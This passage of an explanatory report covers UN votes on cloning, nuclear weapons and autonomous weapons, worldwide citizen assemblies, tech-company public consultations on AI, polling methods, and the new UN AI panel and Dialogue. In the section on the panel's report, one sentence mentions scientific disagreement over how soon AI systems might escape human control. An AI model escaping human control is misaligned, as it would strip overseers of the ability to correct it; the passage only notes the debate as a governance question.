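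The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". "Inasmuch as" can mean either "because" or "to the extent that". On the second reading, a government that saw no conflict between research cloning and human dignity could allow the research and still claim to comply. Even so, Britain, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea voted against the declaration, as did France, which had helped start the process.

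The vote did not stop research on cloning human embryos. Britain, which voted against the declaration, had issued its first licence for the research in 2004 and said the declaration would not change its policy. Scientists in Newcastle reported a cloned human embryo two months after the vote. The United States voted for the declaration, but Congress never passed a national ban, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos.

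Nearly all governments agreed that cloning babies should be banned, but they never adopted a binding worldwide ban because each camp preferred having no treaty to accepting the other's version. Supporters of a full cloning ban rejected a treaty that covered only babies, and their opponents rejected a full ban. A vote confined to cloned babies might have produced a treaty, but the organisers would first have had to persuade supporters of a full ban to allow it.

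It is harder to say whether the lack of a treaty did any harm. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child, but the declaration may have had very little to do with that. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning by national law, and cloning primates is difficult and often kills the offspring.

### The nuclear weapons ban, 2017

The negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons chose to go ahead without the nuclear-armed states. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to call a negotiating conference that could decide by majority, so no country would have a veto. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did nearly all the allies that rely on American nuclear protection.

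On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted against it because the text conflicted with its commitments to NATO, the Western military alliance, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans making, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and helping anyone else to do so. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons out of service and destroy them under an agreed plan. Members must also help victims of the use and testing of nuclear weapons.

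In the Future of Life Institute's *United Nations Adopts Ban on Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads that campaigning non-profit, called the vote "a triumph for global democracy" and said most of the world's countries and citizens had outvoted the nuclear powers. Most countries did vote for the ban. But the nine nuclear-armed states had nearly half the world's people in 2017, and more than half together with Japan, Germany, Turkey and the other allies that stayed away. Many of those people may have favoured a ban, but their governments did not vote for one.

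The 2017 tally also looked lopsided because opponents stayed away instead of voting no. By December 2025, support had hardly changed, but opponents did vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that a resolution urging states to join the treaty passed that month by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions.

The treaty came into force in January 2021, after 50 states ratified it. It had 74 parties in October 2025 and 75 by its first review conference in late 2026, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports. That is about three-fifths of the number of states that voted for the text nine years earlier. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

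Supporters argue that a ban can change the behaviour of states that never join, by making the weapons shameful and harder to finance. In 2026 Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the treaty, pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and to wider French compensation for test victims. Both are gains for the people affected, though veterans and islanders had been pressing for them for decades. But they address past tests rather than present arsenals. The treaty's own parties expressed alarm that nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals and developing new types of weapon.

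Campaigners often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet trade in the mines nearly ceased and many armies destroyed their stocks. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. The ban partly supports the campaigners' argument, but it also suggests that a norm may weaken among its supporters when a hostile neighbour does not share it.

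### Autonomous weapons and military AI

The longest-running of these disputes is over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person makes the targeting decisions, and that an autonomous weapon need not use AI. The laws of war already apply to all these weapons, but governments disagree over whether to add specific bans and limits.

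Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. After almost a decade without agreement, supporters of new rules took the issue to the General Assembly, where they could win by majority vote.

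| Date and body | Subject | For–against–abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, committee | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| December 2024, Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025, Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| December 2025, Assembly | Military AI generally | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
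| December 2025, Assembly | AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| October 2026, committee | Autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Most of these resolutions called for very little. In 2023 the committee requested a report on governments' views. Russia still voted no, arguing that the text would undermine the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia could block any outcome in that group, which helps explain why it defended the forum. In 2024 the Assembly created a further forum for talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In 2025 it encouraged the Geneva experts to finish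 their draft "with a view to future negotiations", wording that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised as a modest approach.

The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The 2025 resolution mainly arranged three days of informal discussion and placed no controls on anyone's technology, so the Americans seem to have been objecting to where such talks might lead.

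In its resolution on nuclear command systems, the Assembly went further and demanded that people keep control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, though some of them had already accepted the central idea. The United States, Britain and France had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the same principle. Governments may well refuse a restraint when the Assembly demands it, even if they have already chosen it themselves.

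In September 2026 the Geneva experts agreed on a text that Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The experts did not say whether the eventual rules should be binding. In the Assembly's committee a month later, 163 states voted for negotiations. China abstained, keeping up what a French analyst quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* called a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

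The parties to the weapons convention then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed opening negotiations, while the United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. The parties agreed on two years of further work by the expert group, which will also recommend whether the result should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

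Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both views are defensible. The parties now have a shared text and a deadline, and the United States and Russia are still taking part. But The Times of Israel mentions reports that Russia has already used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, and Ukrainian firms are working on autonomous swarms. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. When the talks began in 2014, governments could have banned these weapons while hardly any army depended on them, but armies are becoming more dependent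 on them each year.

The majority could instead seek a new protocol. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose one, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if at least 65 parties agree (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Supporters could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as states did to ban landmines. Either route would probably produce stronger rules, but most likely without the United States or Russia. Supporters would then have to hope, as with the nuclear ban, that states outside the agreement feel some pressure to follow it.

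### What majorities achieved without the leading developers

No vote described here made a leading developer give up a technology it wanted. The Soviet Union built its bomb, Britain continued its cloning research, and the nuclear-armed states kept their arsenals. The size of the majority made no visible difference either, since even 163 governments could not get negotiations opened in Geneva.

Majorities did achieve lesser things. They kept subjects on the agenda for decades, set up forums and made governments explain their opposition in public. They could also bind themselves, as the 75 parties to the nuclear ban have done, and that commitment matters if any of them might otherwise have built or hosted nuclear weapons. The votes on autonomous weapons may have put pressure on the Geneva experts to finish their text, although nobody can show that the experts would have failed without the votes.

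A state's opposition can also change between votes. India voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but neither voted against the 2025 one nor abstained. The United States changed sides on military AI within a year. A state that supports or refuses a treaty today may have a different government by the time the treaty is ready.

These few cases probably make voting look worse than it is, because they leave out the successes. Governments tend to call a recorded vote when they disagree, but the Assembly often just approves what the leading powers have already settled. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the main terms of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, before the Assembly endorsed it unanimously in December 1966. Both superpowers also backed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, though it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly ran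 a huge biological weapons programme after joining.

Weapons are also an especially hard test, because a state that gives up a weapon while its rival keeps it may lose a war. A state usually loses much less by giving up a medical technique. Cloning is the only civilian technology among these cases, and one case cannot show how governments would vote on civilian AI, which has both commercial and military value. The effect of the votes is also hard to judge because no one can observe what would have happened without them. States have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and the norm that UN votes helped to express may be part of the reason, but deterrence and luck could also explain it.

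These votes reveal little about what the public in each country would have chosen. The Netherlands came closest to asking its public. In 2016, after a petition against nuclear weapons had gathered about 45,000 signatures, the Dutch parliament pressed the government to join the negotiations on a treaty banning them. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

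## What trials and surveys of people worldwide have found

The Dutch petition came from the public of one country, but since 2009 several organisations have asked ordinary people in dozens of countries the same questions, first about the climate and later about AI. Feinberg hoped for hundreds of millions of participants. The largest of these discussions had about 10,000, so the organisers had to find participants who could represent everyone else.

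### A day's discussion in many countries

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Denmark's parliament, had often brought ordinary Danes into political decisions. Before the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, it tried to do the same worldwide in a project called World Wide Views. According to the board's *World Wide Views on Global Warming* (2009), about 4,000 people in 38 countries attended 44 day-long meetings that September. The Danish and Norwegian foreign ministries and DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, gave money to extend the project to more countries.

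Local partners, such as universities and civil society groups, each tried to recruit about 100 people who resembled their country's or region's population in age, sex, occupation, education and place of residence, leaving out climate experts. Participants received a 40-page booklet, watched short videos and talked at tables of five to eight with a trained moderator. They voted anonymously on 12 set questions, some after each round of discussion. At the end of the day, the people at each table wrote a recommendation in their own words.

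The answers were very similar across countries. About 91 per cent of participants thought it urgent to reach a climate deal in Copenhagen, 88 per cent wanted to hold warming to 2°C or less, and 83 per cent wanted significant punishments for countries that broke their commitments. At least 80 per cent agreed that a deal was urgent in every one of the 38 countries except Russia (67 per cent) and China (51 per cent). Participants in the poorest countries were willing to accept stricter limits on their own emissions than people in richer countries expected of them.

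The Danish Board of Technology took the votes as a sign that the more people learn, the tougher the climate policies they want. The votes alone can't show this, because participants voted only after the videos and the discussion. People willing to spend a whole Saturday on climate policy may also have wanted tough policies already.

The Copenhagen conference ended without the binding deal that nine in ten participants had wanted, and their recommendations had little effect on the press or the negotiators.

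The organisers tried again on 6 June 2015, six months before the Paris climate conference, this time with closer links to the people in charge. The UN climate secretariat helped start the project, the French environment ministry gave financial support for 61 countries, and French embassies helped find local organisers. About 10,000 people in 76 countries took part, according to the Danish Board of Technology Foundation's *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (2015). They answered 34 questions, five of which were about the event itself.

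World Wide Views' *Strong Public Support for a Paris Agreement* reported that 63 per cent of participants wanted governments to do whatever it takes to limit warming to 2°C, and that 79 per cent wanted their own country to cut emissions even if others did not. It also reported that 78 per cent were "very concerned" about climate change, up from 62 per cent in 2009. That rise is hard to interpret because the second project covered twice as many countries and used different participants.

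In December governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. They had already accepted the 2°C limit at a conference in 2010, so the participating citizens had mostly endorsed a target their leaders shared. The citizens may have made the agreement easier to defend at home, but nobody has shown that they changed its terms.

### A hundred people for the whole world

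People at the World Wide Views meetings talked almost entirely to others from their own countries. The Global Assembly of 2021 put people from different countries into the same online discussions. It had nearly $1 million from funders including the Scottish government and the European Climate Foundation, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens’ assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks* (2021).

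According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers first held a lottery to pick 100 points on the globe, using NASA data on population density so that crowded regions were more likely to be chosen. A community organisation near each point then recruited four to six candidates. The organisers held a second lottery among the 675 candidates to choose one person for each point, so that the group matched the world's population in sex, age, schooling and opinions on climate change.

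The 100 members resembled the world's population more closely than any parliament does. China and India had 18 places each, and the United States had five. Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that 70 of the 100 lived on ten dollars a day or less. But there was only one place for about every 80 million people, so most countries had no members, including Haiti and the Pacific island states that climate change threatens most.

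Members spent 68 hours online between October and December, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator, and each received $600. The organisers asked them how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The members wrote a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth and presented a draft at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November.

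In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) interviewed members and organisers and found that the lottery did not always run as planned. Recruiters were supposed to have at least two degrees of separation from the people they recruited, but some chose friends or former colleagues. One recruiter in Latin America thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Some recruiters in authoritarian countries had difficulty inviting random people to a political event.

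Nearly two-thirds of members needed a translator, and some translators shortened a long personal story to one sentence. Taking part was also much harder for some people than for others. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach a translator and an internet connection, then rode back for her night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

At recruitment, about a third of the members answered no when asked whether climate change was a global crisis. Yet Curato and colleagues found neither climate denial nor deep criticism of capitalism in the discussions they analysed. The doubters may have changed their minds or kept quiet. Some may never have been doubters, since recruiters struggled to fill a quota for them. The evaluators also suspected that the choice of expert evidence had narrowed the discussion. Members watched recorded testimony and had little chance to question the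 experts, and many came to see the facilitators as teachers.

Curato and colleagues found "little evidence" that the assembly influenced global climate policy. No government had agreed beforehand to respond to it, and its broad question led to broad recommendations that negotiators could praise without changing anything. *Analysing the Global Assembly’s influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) also discusses how hard it is to connect such an assembly to official climate governance.

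The organisers of a successor assembly have tried to make that connection first. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* describes their work with Brazil, which presided over the 2025 UN climate conference, on an assembly of 105 people from more than 60 countries about food and climate. According to a press release, PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025), citizens would have "a direct, formal role" in climate policy. This is an improvement on 2021, although negotiators can still disregard what the citizens want. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI governance among the subjects for future work.

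### The assembly on genome editing

Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed an assembly on genome editing before the climate assembly met. Their proposal appeared in *Science* less than two years after He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins. At least 100 people from around the world would meet for a week or more. They would hear experts and advocates, discuss the evidence in small groups and then together, and write a report. An advisory committee representing different interests would check that the information they received was balanced.

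Dianne Nicol, a law professor, and her co-authors suggested asking the assembly whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. Nicol told Wellcome Connecting Science that she did not think the assembly should have to answer whether to prohibit heritable editing. Leaving out that question would have made agreement easier, but it would also have left out the choice that worried Feinberg most, which was whether to make permanent changes to human beings at all.

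The plan was to hold national events before the worldwide assembly, and organisers in the United States, Britain, Australia and China already had funding for them, according to the University of Canberra. In September 2022, Britain held a jury of 21 people who had experience of genetic conditions, in themselves or their families. A majority voted to ask the government to consider changing the law so that doctors could edit embryos to prevent serious conditions. British law still forbids such editing. The worldwide assembly seems never to have met.

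In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) drew on the national events to argue that random selection does not guarantee a representative conversation. He recommended recruiting some people with a personal stake and more people with marginal views. This might have helped the Global Assembly, where the minority views vanished, but it would also make the final vote a worse estimate of public opinion. Organisers would need to be clear about whether they want a representative conversation or an accurate estimate.

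### Consultations by technology companies

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began its consultations with a pilot on climate misinformation. In December 2022 it held a much larger forum on bullying in the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual worlds. Meta reported a sample of 6,488 people from 32 countries. Its partner, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reported that "more than 6,300" people took part in the discussions.

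The Stanford team uses deliberative polling. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. This shows how opinions changed, which World Wide Views could not do because its participants voted only after their discussions. After the metaverse forum, more people supported letting the platform's owner record video in members-only spaces to deal with bullies. By then Meta was already moving its attention from the metaverse to AI, and its later forums were about chatbots.

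In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams had applied for these Democratic Inputs grants. Some teams had people vote on each other's proposals, and others used AI to summarise discussions. The teams reported that people recruited online tended to be more enthusiastic about AI, and that a small group with strong opinions could make compromise difficult. OpenAI then set up a team to work on public input. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, compared their judgements with its written rules, and changed some rules where the two differed.

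Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what people had chosen. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, to consult roughly 1,000 Americans. The consultation used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike, so the organisers can find statements that are popular in every group. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

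The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI system uses to judge its own answers during training. About half of it overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. A model trained on it did as well as a comparison model in language and mathematics and showed less social bias on a standard test. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

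| Consultation | Participants | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, December 2022 | 6,488 people in 32 countries | How far platform owners are responsible for preventing bullying in the metaverse |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 people in the United States | Which principles an AI assistant should follow |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" |
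| Meta, October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should interact with users and offer them personalised help |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in various countries | Which of several answers from a model is best, and why |

In 2025 the Stanford lab organised a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users, such as booking a flight. Several companies sponsored it, including Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle, and the participants came from the United States and India. Joint sponsorship makes it harder for one company to shape the exercise around its own product, but all the sponsors had an interest in people using agents.

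People in these exercises were asked how the product should behave, which is the part a company can most easily change to suit its customers. None were asked whether a company should build the technology.

### Polls about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project later started the Global Dialogues, which question about 1,000 people in some 70 countries every couple of months. Participants, recruited online, answer ordinary poll questions, then write their own replies and vote on each other's. They don't talk to each other, so each round demands much less of them than an assembly would. The main advantage of repeating the rounds is that researchers can notice changes of opinion while a technology is spreading. In 2025, participants said they trusted AI chatbots more than they trusted either their elected representatives or the companies that make the chatbots.

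Conventional polls have larger samples. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned and 16 per cent more excited. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were.

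Pew also asked how far people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own country, compared with 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, which develops far less AI than the United States or China. The medians for those two countries were 37 per cent and 27 per cent.

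Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international laws. In emerging economies, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. In a worldwide vote, enthusiasm for AI would probably come from the countries that have built the least of it, where many people may see it as a chance to catch up or may have had less experience of its failures.

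Few pollsters have asked people in many countries how fast AI should develop. In a 2025 Gallup survey in the United States, 80 per cent preferred to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, rather than develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. In the same survey, 97 per cent said that AI safety should be subject to rules when no trade-off was involved. The difference is fairly small, but it suggests that support for regulation can fall when it means slower development. All these polls date from 2025 or earlier, and opinions may have changed since.

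### What a sample can show

A random survey of 1,000 people can usefully estimate the opinions of billions because everyone has the same chance of being chosen. If a share *p* of the population supports a policy, 95 out of 100 random samples of *n* people will give a result within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) of *p*. This margin is widest, at roughly 0.98/√*n*, when opinion is evenly split.

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a poll of 100 has one of about 10. To halve the margin, a pollster needs four times as many people. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent the world nearly as well as they can represent Belgium, provided everyone on Earth had an equal chance of being selected.

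If the Global Assembly had voted 55 to 45 on some question, support in the world as a whole could have been anywhere from 45 to 65 per cent, even with perfect random selection. The vote would therefore not have shown what the majority wanted. For China alone, which had 18 members, the margin of error would have been 23 points. Sampling error is much less likely to reverse majorities of nine to one, like many of those in World Wide Views.

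World totals can also mislead if each country contributes a similar number of people. In 2009 a meeting in Saint Lucia, which has fewer than 200,000 inhabitants, counted for about as much as one in China. So although 91 per cent of participants wanted a deal, the share of the world's population that wanted one could have been rather different.

The formula covers only the error that comes from selecting people at random. It assumes that everyone selected agrees to take part, understands the question and answers honestly. Refusals can easily cause a larger error than chance does. If 30 per cent of the people invited accept, and 80 per cent of them favour a policy that only half of the refusers favour, the survey will show 80 per cent support when the true figure is 59 per cent. Inviting ten times as many people would not correct this error, though it would make the result look more precise.

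Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a website, the Moral Machine, to ask visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. By 2018 they had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, one of the largest samples ever. Visitors in most places preferred to save more lives, and the preference for saving the young was weaker in East Asia. But the visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so even a sample this large is weak evidence of how humanity would vote.

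Online surveys also miss the roughly 2.2 billion people who do not use the internet. Most are poor, and many live in the countries where enthusiasm for AI seems highest. Pollsters can reach them by telephone or in person, as Pew did in many countries, but this costs much more. Translation adds uncertainty too, because a phrase such as "more concerned than excited" may be stronger in one language than in another.

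Fear of the state is harder to correct for. At the Chinese meetings in 2009, 29 per cent of participants had no opinion on the urgency of a deal or did not wish to answer. Among the rest, 72 per cent called it urgent, close to the Russian figure. Some of the 29 per cent may have avoided the question because it is delicate in China to say what the government should sign, while others may just have been unsure.

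Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how much people hide their views. They show one random group several harmless statements and ask each person only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus one sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone revealing their own answer. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China and reported in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points. Organisers of a worldwide consultation could use it for a few questions, but not for an open discussion.

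### Considered judgements and quick answers

Organisers of deliberations often say that their results are better than those of polls. In October 2009 an adviser to World Wide Views complained in Common Dreams that news reports of its results appeared beside a survey that contradicted them. That same week, Pew reported that 57 per cent of Americans saw solid evidence of global warming, down from 71 per cent a year and a half earlier. In 2015 the organisers of World Wide Views said a survey by the polling company GlobeScan was "wrong" to find falling support for a strong climate deal. They argued that pollsters interrupt people for a few minutes and get shallow answers, whereas their own participants had studied the subject for a day.

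They had a point about shallow answers, but the two results did not necessarily conflict. GlobeScan found that 42 per cent wanted their government to take the lead in setting ambitious targets, and World Wide Views found that 63 per cent wanted governments to do whatever it takes. Someone could want strong action from everyone and still prefer another country to lead. Politicians who face election have good reason to want both a poll, which estimates what the public thinks now, and a deliberation, which suggests what it might think after a day of study.

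On the broad question of climate action, the two methods give similar results. In 2024 the economist Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. People could answer that question without a day of discussion. Discussion matters more for questions that most people have never considered, such as whether fast-growing economies should cut their emissions or only slow their growth. The Chinese participants of 2009 split 45 to 52 on that question, and a telephone interviewer could hardly have explained the choice to them.

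There is less to compare on AI, but people seem to want rules in both settings. In Meta's 2023 forum, participants accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations as long as users know about it. They also tended to leave with a somewhat better opinion of AI than they arrived with. The Danish organisers believed that learning made people stricter about the climate, so discussion apparently does not move opinion in the same direction on every subject. The briefing material may have caused some of the change in both cases.

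### Who chooses the question

Sponsors usually choose the question and can ignore the answer. The French energy company ENGIE helped pay for World Wide Views in 2015, and industry groups helped select the questions, along with climate experts and civil society representatives. This does not prove bias, and the participants did call for carbon taxes. But the result depends heavily on the question, which people who come for a day have little time to challenge.

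Meta introduced its forums in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) as "a new method for making decisions", but its later page about the whole programme describes them as providing "rich insights" for its products and policies. Market research also gives a company insights, and the company has no duty to act on them. By the standard Ovadya and colleagues proposed, a forum that only provides insights would earn a low grade, however well the participants discussed the question.

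The organisers have a reasonable reply to part of this. The Danish Board of Technology used set questions because it wanted answers that negotiators could use and researchers could compare across countries. It had a scientific board check the material, tested it on focus groups, and let participants write recommendations as well. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that ran forums for Meta, argues that such forums are feasible and lead to informed discussion and "concrete and actionable recommendations" (BIT). John Dryzek argues more broadly, in his foreword to the evaluation of the Global Assembly, that critics should compare an assembly with the other ways for citizens to influence global decisions, such as campaigning groups based mostly in rich countries, and not only with an ideal.

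These replies are fairly convincing about the quality of the discussions, but nobody is obliged to act on the results. Organisers who want a sponsor to commit to acting usually have to accept the sponsor's question, and they lose its attention if they choose independence. The Global Assembly's organisers chose independence. They wanted to build citizen power "independent of institutional power", in the words of Carnegie Endowment (2023), and some expected institutions to ignore the recommendations, as they largely did.

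A sponsor could reduce the conflict by letting participants set part of the agenda and by promising, before the first meeting, to answer every recommendation publicly within a fixed time. It could still reject recommendations, but it would have to explain why to the participants.

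## How AI is governed internationally now, compared with the early proposals

Ordinary people have almost no formal part in the bodies that the United Nations has set up for AI since 2024. Governments created these bodies and experts advise them, while anyone else may submit papers or perhaps attend a meeting. The bodies deal only with civilian AI, because governments debate military uses elsewhere.

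### Two resolutions, a compact and two new bodies

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States, by consensus in March 2024, and another, drafted by China, that July. Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* lists both titles, which reflect what each sponsor wanted. The American title refers to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, and the Chinese title to "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills and equipment they lack.

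Neither resolution created an institution. In September 2024, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. This agreement was part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on the internet, data and AI attached to a larger agreement called the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment, but the Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. It then adopted the Pact by consensus, which at the UN means only that nobody insisted on a vote, so governments can still disagree considerably about a text adopted this way.

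The Assembly settled the details eleven months later, in August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, again by consensus. The panel would have 40 members, each serving for three years in a personal capacity, and would publish a yearly report that could inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue would meet in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), it is the first forum on AI governance that has an Assembly mandate and is open to every state. Until then, governments had worked on the subject mostly at home or in smaller groups such as the G7.

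The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members. Newsday reports that 117 states approved them, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members of the UN did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia were among those in favor, as were Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, a Russian specialist in AI regulation.

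The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel was "a significant overreach" and that the UN had no business dictating how countries govern AI. She also complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had picked the panel's members. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but that doesn't explain why the UN chose these 40 over the rest.

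### What the scientists reported

The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report covers seven fields, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

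The panel found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has another 15 per cent. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world, and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

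Like a science court or a fact forum, the panel leaves policy to others, but it does not have opposing scientists cross-examine each other in public. It included only findings that had broad scientific consensus, as Ressa explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

This caution makes the report hard to dismiss, but it can exclude claims on which good scientists disagree, such as those about how soon AI systems might escape human control. Governments need to know what scientists think about this, even if their opinions differ. The panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and waiting for consensus makes the delay longer. The panel could reduce the problem by publishing minority opinions, as many courts do.

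The panel also has to keep the trust of governments. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. The panel's two American members serve over their government's objection, so the panel starts at a disadvantage in the country with three-quarters of that computing power. It plans a fuller report for 2027.

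### What the Dialogue produced

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states came to the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of its co-chairs, the Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment" (quoted in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026), a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. Governments signed no comparable agreement in Geneva. The meeting ended with a call, reported in Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of governance, which few governments would oppose.

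The organisers had gathered over 1,500 written submissions since January, from organisations and individuals in every region. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. So a vote among governments could rank the issues quite differently from a consultation of everyone else.

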